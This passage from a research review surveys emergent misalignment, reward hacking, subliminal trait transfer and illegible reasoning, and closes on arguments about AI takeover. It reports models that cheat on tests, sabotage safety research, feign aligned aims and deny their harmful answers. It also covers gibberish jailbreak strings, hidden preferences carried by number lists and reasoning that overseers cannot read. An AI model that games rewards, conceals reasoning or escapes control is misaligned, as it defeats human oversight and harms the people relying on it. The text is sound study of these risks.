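One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most of the text about AI. Two more read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. In one case the documents described AI systems that behaved badly when the stakes were high, and in the other they described systems that behaved well. Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and had it choose between a good action and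 a bad one. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second:

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had at most a weak preference for the good action. The documents about well-behaved AI gave it a strong preference, which carried over to situations that the documents did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had only a small effect in the situations they covered and none in the others, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many descriptions of AI behaving badly.

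The benefit of the good examples persisted after further training. When all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, which a simple theory of role models would not predict. The good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

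Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at full length, and the models only had to choose between two written options, which is an easy test. But theirs is the only one of these experiments that changed pretraining, and it shows that text about AI in a model's pretraining data can affect how the model acts when told that it is an AI.

### Cheating with and without permission

A model can also learn bad behaviour without anyone writing examples of it. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, it may learn to pass the automatic tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) first taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on tasks where they worked. At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, try to sabotage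 AI safety research, and pretend to share its developers' aims.

The most reliable remedy tested was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Similarly, training a model on insecure code does not make it broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code.

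In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the answers the tests expected. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but not if their instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

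Both the misalignment and the benefit of inoculation prompting vary between experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

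Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to reward hack in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

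The method did work for a less familiar connection. When the documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more easily than override old ones. The model's stated opinion of cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it. People's ordinary view of cheating was a better predictor, presumably because the model had absorbed that view from far more text.

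### Rewarding good behaviour

If the effects of training on bad behaviour spread, the effects of training on good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations in which each trait would matter. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait.

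This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version of the experiment, the added conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. For example, on programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

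The improvement came from rewarding good traits. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations, the model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The model trained on good traits refused requests more often than the comparison model in the alignment tests (23.9% versus 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused, so greater caution does not fully explain the improvement.

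The transfer is less surprising than a model trained on insecure code saying that humans should be enslaved. Many of the tests measure some form of honesty, which was one of the things the researchers rewarded. But in the health-only version, a rule limited to medical conversations would have earned the same reward, and the model still learned something broader.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice. Its score on a health test fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the 0.35 lost by a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. But its score on general questions about its values fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model, so it learned the bad medical behavior without most of the broader change in character. The comparison does not show whether its good traits limited that change, because a long period of ordinary reinforcement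 learning might have had the same effect.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues put these findings into a general theory, which they call the persona selection model. They acknowledge that several earlier writers had proposed similar ideas. According to the theory, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. One can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training will make the Assistant more like that character.

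The simplest version treats fine-tuning as evidence about who is speaking. If c is a possible character and the training examples are requests xᵢ with answers yᵢ, then

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) · Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c).

Here P(c) is how likely the character was before fine-tuning, and the product measures how well that character accounts for the answers. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning, with a 0.9% chance that it is careless and a 0.1% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that these characters would put an undisclosed security hole in a program 2%, 30% and 90% of the time. A few insecure answers then have a large effect:

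| Character | Before training | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 99% | 85% | 0.8% |
| Careless | 0.9% | 12% | 25% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 4% | 74% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might be equally willing to write it. The examples would then provide no evidence about which character is speaking, so the percentages would stay at their starting values. The theory explains inoculation prompting this way.

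The formula also suggests why the model does not learn the narrow rule. A character who sabotages programs but is kind in every other way would explain the examples as well as a generally malicious character does. More examples of the same kind could not change the odds between the two, so those odds would depend entirely on P(c), which comes from pretraining. Human writing includes many malicious people but hardly anyone who is malicious only when writing Python. In Goodman's terms, "malicious" is an entrenched predicate, unlike "malicious only when writing Python". Pretraining may therefore provide a record of which patterns people have found worth projecting, which the image classifiers and game agents lacked.

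The theory also covers stranger cases, such as a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names would probably have lived in the 19th century.

Taken literally, the formula predicts more misalignment than Vetter and colleagues found. It implies that after 6,000 examples, a model should assign almost no probability to the Assistant being well-meaning, but the fine-tuned models they tested gave misaligned answers only in a minority of cases. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

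### Models that disown their harmful answers

A person who turned malicious would normally be malicious in everything, including how they see themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models are consistent in this way. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of harmful examples and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

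The three models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and bad medical advice were consistent. At least one in ten of their answers was harmful on 87% to 93% of the questions, and they chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time.

The other three models, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively, but always chose the aligned description. Weckauff and colleagues call these "inverted personas". The models also failed to identify their own most harmful answers. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split after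 training on the same six datasets, though less sharply.

The persona selection model can explain this by supposing that the character is a liar. Someone who hides security holes in a customer's program would probably also claim to be trustworthy. But bad medical advice deceives people too, and the model trained on it chose the misaligned description. If a malicious character can either admit or deny its nature, the theory doesn't predict how the model will describe itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training can change the traits behind harmful behaviour without much changing those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for these two sets of traits were almost at right angles inside each model.

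The split may also come from how people made the examples. All three sets that produced consistent models came from one research team, and the other three came from two other teams. The legal and security examples come from a collection that Vetter and colleagues describe as filtered to leave only subtle harm. A model trained on subtle harm might be less likely to describe itself as a villain. The same collection includes medical advice, and training Qwen on that advice would show whether the subject or the style of the examples matters more.

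### How far the character's name predicts behaviour

Calling a model "malicious" helps predict which way its behaviour will shift in subjects it was not trained on, and whether changing the instructions will prevent that shift. The label is much less useful for predicting how often the model will misbehave, which kinds of harm it will do, or what it will say about itself.

If models had a single trait of goodness or badness, those that did well on one alignment test would also do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores across a range of OpenAI models and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107. This was higher than expected by chance, and one common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with about 15% to 21% by chance. But most of the differences between models depended on something more specific than a generally good or bad character.

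Some behaviour does not seem to come from a character. Researchers can use a model's gradients to build strings of near-gibberish that make it comply with harmful requests. No human character would be more willing to help because a request contained such a string. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit bugs in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant, much as a drug might change a person's behaviour. Even if they are right, knowing the character is not enough to predict the system's behaviour.

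After fine-tuning, the Assistant's preferences can also affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. In one test, a user's message described a coin flip that would decide whether the model got a task it liked or one it disliked, but stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the same model before fine-tuning typically gave the two results about equal probability.

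Marks and colleagues point out that the evidence from inside the networks may be biased toward the theory. The features that support it are those a model keeps from pretraining, and these may be easier for researchers to interpret than features the model develops later. They also expect that much longer reinforcement learning could give a model goals that belong to no character, since networks trained from scratch on chess and Go learn to pursue goals without any characters to draw on. They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but they were unsure whether it would remain as useful.

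## Pretrained models that learn from or write text people cannot read

Pretraining on human text gives language models many features that people have words for, such as a malicious character. Text that means nothing to a human reader can still change those features. For example, a model can develop a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers. A model may also use such text in place of ordinary language, writing part of its reasoning on hard problems in words that nobody can follow.

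### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, and called the effect subliminal learning. Researchers take two copies of one model and give the first, the teacher, a trait, usually through an instruction such as "You love owls". They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

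The size of the effect varies with the model and the training settings. Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only for a few animals, such as cats and pandas. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, produced it for more animals by changing the settings. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher model that favored wolves named them in 50.4% under one configuration and 97.9% under another.

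It isn't always clear which ordinary words describe what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier experiments used only teachers that liked something, so they could not distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) observe that a student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which favours a real preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also become more likely to choose traits related to the teacher's, and Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine.

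People cannot see the trait in the numbers, and when Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the lists, none could identify the animal. The lists might still contain a meaning too faint to detect. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write slightly more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights (its internal numbers) before making both teacher and student from it. The noise should disrupt associations learned from human text and weaken any effect that depends on them, but the student's change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. The link between animal and numbers therefore seems to depend mostly on arbitrary details of the model's weights, though meaning could still contribute a little.

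### Why imitation can transfer the trait

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for why the student should resemble its teacher even in ways the data do not mention. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

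η JᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input, imitation moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to it, and never directly away.

A made-up model with two weights, u and v, shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same model. Let u be the model's preference for owls and u + v the number it writes. Raising the teacher's u by 0.1 raises its number by 0.1. A student trained only to match that number will split the change evenly, raising u and v by 0.05 each, so it gains half of the teacher's increase in preference for owls. If the student instead started from a model whose number is v − u, it would match the teacher by raising v by 0.05 and lowering u by 0.05, which would reduce its preference for owls.

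The argument covers small changes to the weights, but most of these teachers have the same weights as the student and differ only in their instructions. Blank and colleagues offer a partial explanation for these cases. They measured the average change that a trait instruction made to the teacher's internal activity, and treated it as a direction, like the "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o. When they removed this direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. When they added it to a teacher with no instruction, students still acquired the trait. Fine-tuning had shifted the student's activity in almost the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new preference.

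This also helped to predict which traits would transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the direction to the original model did not make it favour the animal, and students did not learn to favour it either. The researchers then steered teachers with random directions. Students learned those too, but showed no recognizable trait. Students apparently copy a direction whether or not it means anything, and people can name the result only if the direction already had a meaning from pretraining.

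Hadley and Gultepe's results fit this account less well. Their students imitated the teacher's direction when the researchers had steered the teacher, but not when they had given it an instruction. However, the researchers compared both kinds of student with a direction derived from the request "Tell me about cats", which may differ from the direction produced by an instruction to love cats.

The accidental connections behind subliminal learning may come from superposition, the overlap between features that can also make image classifiers vulnerable. In the toy networks of *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), suppressing superposition also suppressed subliminal learning. The evidence from language models was weaker. The number lists activated new features, but those features were no more likely to concern animals than the ones activated by ordinary numbers.

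### The LoRA critique

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of a cheap method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a table of weights W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction built from two narrow tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of 16 million weights, LoRA with a rank r of 8 trains only 64,000 numbers. The rank also limits how many independent directions the correction can use.

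The researchers trained students on 10,000 number lists at different ranks and asked each student for its favourite animal 5,000 times, using 50 wordings. As the rank increased, the effect usually grew and then shrank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and those for owls, eagles and wolves at rank 64. The preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. No preference transferred under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three different models.

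Later experiments show that the effect doesn't require LoRA, although LoRA makes the trait easier to transfer from a small dataset. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in the small model Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and the simplest form of gradient descent. In Qwen, the effect no longer rises and then falls with LoRA rank when researchers choose a suitable learning rate for each rank. High ranks and full fine-tuning also work if the student trains on far more lists, up to a million for full fine-tuning.

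The evidence better supports the other half of the critique, that the effect is fragile. Qwen's standard instructions begin by identifying it as Qwen. A student fine-tuned with those instructions at rank 32 named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with them, but only 12.9% when tested without them. Nief and colleagues also switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual words. For cats and eagles, applying it only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except that word produced almost none.

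"Loves wolves" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for what this student learned, because no person loves wolves only after hearing the name of a particular product. The preference resembles the narrow rule "malicious only when writing Python", which models trained on insecure code did not seem to learn. The lists all came after the same standard instructions, so nothing in the training data favoured a preference that would persist without those instructions.

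### How much the shared start matters

Tang and colleagues used families of small models whose starting weights and training text they could vary separately. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved some animal, and each matching control trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The researchers counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and measured its gain over the matching control in those cases. For Pythia-160M the results were as follows:

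| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the smallest effect was statistically significant, so a shared start is not necessary. But without one the effect is usually tiny. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

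Transfer between different models was easier when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of from numbers the teacher had written. With the probabilities, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs. However, the list included probabilities for animal names. In a related test, leaving animal names out of the comparison removed almost all the transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. Much of the signal that passed between different models was apparently one people could have named.

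In some models, a table of number frequencies captures much of the signal, though nothing in the table would give a reader reason to connect it with bears or dogs. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws that had the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in a larger model, OLMo-1B. Earlier studies of chat models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so order must matter in those models too.

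The number patterns depend on a particular network, unlike the faint patterns in photographs, which taught even networks of other designs to recognize real deer. In this way they are more like the flaws that only one image classifier has. This dependence makes hidden patterns a somewhat less likely explanation for why Gemma models became misaligned after training on conversations written by GPT-4o mini, since the models came from different developers. The explanation is still possible, because Tang and colleagues cite two other teams that passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose, with every explicit reference to the preferences filtered out.

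### Reasoning that switches languages

Models can also begin to write unreadable text during normal training, without researchers arranging it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, one of many recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format, not on the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

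For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

reward = (words in the target language) / (all words).

This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, which raised the possibility that the mixing had been useful.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured how often models from different stages of training switched languages when answering 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. A pretrained Qwen model switched in 14.8% of its answers, and a version fine-tuned on human examples and preferences in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, from the same family but trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, switched in 77.4%. DeepSeek's models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero switched in only 10.9% of answers and R1 in 27.1%, although DeepSeek had reported more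 switching in R1-Zero. The researchers suggest that this discrepancy may arise because they always took the most probable token.

They then prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English in response to the Chinese problems, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Some of the benefit of switching to English may come from words such as "undefined", which is a single token and less ambiguous than its Chinese equivalents. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages more on harder problems, and that the languages in the written reasoning matched those in the model's internal activity.

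Language mixing is unexpected but not alien. A bilingual reader can usually follow it, and bilingual people do the same thing in conversation.

### "Marinade" and "illusions"

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an Apollo Research and OpenAI study of covert misbehaviour, includes samples of stranger language from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that o3 used words such as "illusions", "marinade" and "overshadow" in consistent but opaque ways. In one passage o3 wrote "they parted disclaim marinade" and kept returning to the phrase "they parted illusions". The odd words seem to have been more common when o3 answered difficult science questions than in the tests of covert behaviour, so they were not limited to deception.

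People can read each of these words but cannot say what it contributes, and the presence of "marinade" among them would have been hard to predict. Only the answer that follows the reasoning earns a reward here, whereas the gibberish that reward models favour earned a high score itself.

One explanation is that the words are leftover habits. DeepSeek's training method shows how such a habit could arise. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and each answer receives the score

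A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where r is its own reward. If four answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token in an answer more or less likely according to that one score. A useless word that happens to appear mostly in right answers becomes more common, and later training has little reason to remove it unless it causes mistakes. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy did little to prevent this in R1-Zero. Its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps.

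The words might instead have acquired a private use. If "marinade" came to mark a particular step in an argument, the model could rely on it as people rely on technical terms. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show that the reward would permit this. It depends only on the total probability of the right answer y to a question x,

π(y|x) = Σ π(z|x) · π(y|x, z),

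where the sum covers every possible reasoning text z. A model could replace its English reasoning with arbitrary symbols and, if it used those symbols correctly, earn exactly the same reward. Fine-tuning on written examples doesn't allow this, because it penalizes the model for departing from the words of the reasoning as well as the answer.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this drift limits the reward a model can reach, but that result is less relevant to readability than it sounds. They measure drift by the KL divergence from human writing, which includes human errors. If people answer a question wrongly 40% of the time, a model that almost never does has a very large divergence, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. They acknowledge that the drift in their proof could come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people cannot solve, a model that wrote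 typical human reasoning and then gave the right answer would have to be using the words in a new way.

A third possibility is that the strange text helps the model compute the answer, perhaps just by giving it more steps before it answers. Sullivan and Koller describe an experiment in which Jose (2025) removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning and performance fell considerably. This is evidence that some of the text is useful. But the removed passages may have contained some sensible content, and a model might also do worse because it wasn't trained on reasoning with gaps.

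Replacing words would distinguish the explanations better than deleting them. If replacing "marinade" with random words of the same length did not hurt performance, its meaning could not matter, although the extra steps might. If random words hurt performance but a suitable plain English phrase did not, that would be good evidence that "marinade" has a private meaning. If the word is only a leftover habit, neither replacing nor deleting it should hurt performance.

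Sullivan and Koller's experiments partly test these explanations. When the task required something the starting model could not already do, their models' language drifted more under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning on examples. Separate runs from the same model and data also drifted in different ways. If particular words were especially good for reasoning, different runs should have tended to converge on them. The choice of words therefore looks largely accidental, which is consistent with the words being either a leftover habit or a private code.

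The result also suggests that some models get their vocabulary from earlier models. The evaluation organization METR obtained a sample of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the fragment "Ear illusions" and stray quotation marks where words should be. GPT-5 is unlikely to have arrived at "illusions" independently of o3, so its training may have continued from o3's or included text that o3 wrote.

Newer models still produce unusual language, but not always more of it. In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller wrote that the problem was growing among leading models and that users had built translators for the jargon of Anthropic's Claude. One translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge", so at least some of this language has a plain equivalent. In OpenAI's models, the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts fell from 0.016% for GPT-5 to 0.012% for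 GPT-5.2, but was 0.55% for the later coding model Codex 5.3.

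## The argument from strange features to strange goals

A chatbot that reasons in words such as "marinade", which nobody can explain, might have motives that are just as strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that strange motives would be fatal in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out their central argument roughly as follows:

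1. Anything like current training will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour.
2. What such an AI would most want is a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build a superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and create an almost worthless world.

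Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible but uncertain. He accepts a version of the second for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but denies that developers have to build such an AI. He joined Anthropic soon after writing the essay, but speaks only for himself on this subject.

### Why a strange drive might have a terrible favourite outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them drives for things like sex and calories. Those drives helped people leave descendants until people invented contraception and ice cream. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin is a small example of the same mismatch.

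In an older version of the argument, known as the fragility of value, an AI has nearly all human values but lacks one, such as the dislike of boredom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that current technology is too crude to get that close to human values. He expects parts of an AI's goals to be roughly right on the training data, but to be maximized by outcomes very different from what people had hoped for.

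In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the rarity of odd behaviour doesn't reassure them. They take the oddities as evidence that an AI is pursuing something other than what its developers intended. They also argue that a superintelligence would have so many new options that nearly every choice would be extreme by the standards of its training, much as most modern food would have been for our ancestors. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and cite a theorem about linear goals (weighted sums of quantities).

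Suppose a planner divides 100 acres between wheat and woodland, and values an acre of wheat at 1 and an acre of woodland at 0.99. It will plant wheat on all 100 acres. The result changes if each extra acre of either kind is worth less than the last. A planner that maximizes √(wheat) + 0.99√(woodland) will plant about 50.5 acres of wheat and leave about 49.5 acres of woodland. But if the goal leaves out woodland entirely, the planner will plant wheat on all 100 acres under either formula. The argument is therefore stronger when an AI's goals give no weight to something people value than when they give it slightly the wrong weight.

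The third premise also requires the AI to have a reason to want power. In a passage Carlsmith quotes from their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI has a huge mix of preferences, at least one is probably impossible to satisfy fully. The AI could then always do slightly better by using a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI only some reason to take over, and that the risk of failure or an aversion to the methods required could outweigh a small gain. The book's argument works if taking over has almost no downside for the AI, which is more likely for a vastly superior system than for the first AIs that can do useful research.

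### Human concepts as possible motives

Carlsmith's main doubt about the first premise is about the comparison with evolution. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean in pretraining, so those concepts are already available as motives when developers start to reward its answers. The model could still understand honesty perfectly without having it as a goal, so Carlsmith claims only that early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape the model's goals. The experiments on emergent misalignment support this, since narrow training often strengthened characters that the model already represented.

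Carlsmith uses "human-like" to describe motives built from human concepts, whether or not any person has those motives. An AI that wanted only paperclips would count if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do. Pretraining could therefore make an AI's goals easier to describe without making them any safer, since a goal can be easy to describe and still be wrong, as "go right" was.

Carlsmith also thinks that pessimists count the evidence selectively. They treated the erratic Bing chatbot Sydney as a sign that alignment is hard, but did not treat the many better-behaved chatbots as a sign that it is easy. A commenter on the essay replies that good behaviour is not much evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because their theory allows for it. For example, an AI that cares only about reward would behave well as long as people could control it, and might stop once it could escape.

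The commenter has a point, because an observation favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith describes an observation that might meet this test. Models were already close to being able to scheme, but nobody had seen a model reason that it was an alien, that its favourite world would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore take over. The schemes researchers had seen mostly served goals people could recognize, such as survival or a high score. This is some evidence against the first premise, though it counts little against a theory that predicts such reasoning only in much more capable systems.

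### What an image classifier suggests

Even if an AI's motives are strange, Carlsmith argues, the conclusion does not follow. An image classifier is alien in a similar sense, since an altered picture of a gorilla can make it answer "school bus". Yet classifiers still label most new photographs correctly. Carlsmith compares two tasks:

- Given a set of pictures, find those that contain cats and choose one.
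- Given a set of possible actions, find those that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions and choose one.

If ordinary training can teach the first task well enough to work outside the training data, Carlsmith sees no reason in principle why it could not teach the second. Calling an AI's motives strange means that it will behave oddly on some inputs. Predicting disaster also requires showing that the AI will behave oddly on the inputs it actually meets, and that this behaviour will include seizing power.

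Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different standard that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI may still be honest whenever it matters. Similarly, two people can disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched cases but agree in almost every real one, and this doesn't mean that one of them must be untrustworthy.

Carlsmith admits he is not an expert on how well classifiers generalize, and the record is more mixed than the analogy suggests. Mouton and colleagues found, using tissue slides, that blurring and similar damage can ruin an ordinary classifier's accuracy even without an attacker. Classifiers and agents also fail differently. A classifier that mistakes a gorilla for a bus has simply made an error, but the CoinRun agent still avoided enemies skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky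 and Soares fear.

The dispute is then about how unfamiliar the important inputs will be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations unlike its training, just because it is more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to separate the increase in intelligence from the move to unfamiliar situations. They could make an AI more capable in a setting where it has no chance to do serious harm, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. In the talk, Carlsmith compares this to getting to know a computer emulation of a person's brain before giving it an important job. It would be a mistake to give the emulation an untested intelligence drug on its first day.

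Developers could also keep checking a random sample of an AI's work after deployment. If the AI could not tell which cases they would check, dangerous opportunities would look just like the cases on which it was still being trained.

All of this takes time. An audience member described a scenario in which AI researchers invent a new kind of system, learn that a rival has stolen the old one, and have two months to put a million copies of the new one in charge of research. Carlsmith agreed that what people had learned about the old system's safety might not apply to a new one.

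### When the agent searches for an exception

Another member of the audience raised a more basic problem with the analogy. A classifier labels the pictures it is given, whereas a capable agent may search through a huge number of plans. Searching against a classifier quickly turns up pictures that it gets wrong. The questioner thought that people are similar: they agree about everyday choices but might disagree violently about the best of all possible options, because an intensive search finds very unusual ones.

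Zhang and colleagues attacked a Llama reward model by searching for inputs it would overrate, and found gibberish that it scored above good answers. Testing the model only on random strings would have made it look safe.

Carlsmith agrees that intense search is a reason to worry about generalization, but distinguishes a standard that an agent maximizes from a rule that it uses to reject actions. An honest person refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead to five lies later, and does not search for the most honest possible sentence. Carlsmith wants an AI to refuse to resist shutdown, or to copy itself out of its developers' control, in the same way. Nothing then pushes the AI towards the strangest action that its concept of honesty would approve, just as a cat classifier does not have to produce the most catlike picture possible.

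This works well for an agent that has only the rule. A useful agent also has a task, and its search for the best way to do the task can find mistakes in the rule. Suppose an AI wants to make as much money as possible, and one plan in 100 is forbidden. The rule catches 999 forbidden plans in every 1,000, so the chance that any given plan is forbidden but gets through is one in 100,000. If the AI considers n plans and the rule's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one forbidden plan gets through is

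1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

| Plans considered | Chance that a forbidden plan gets through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
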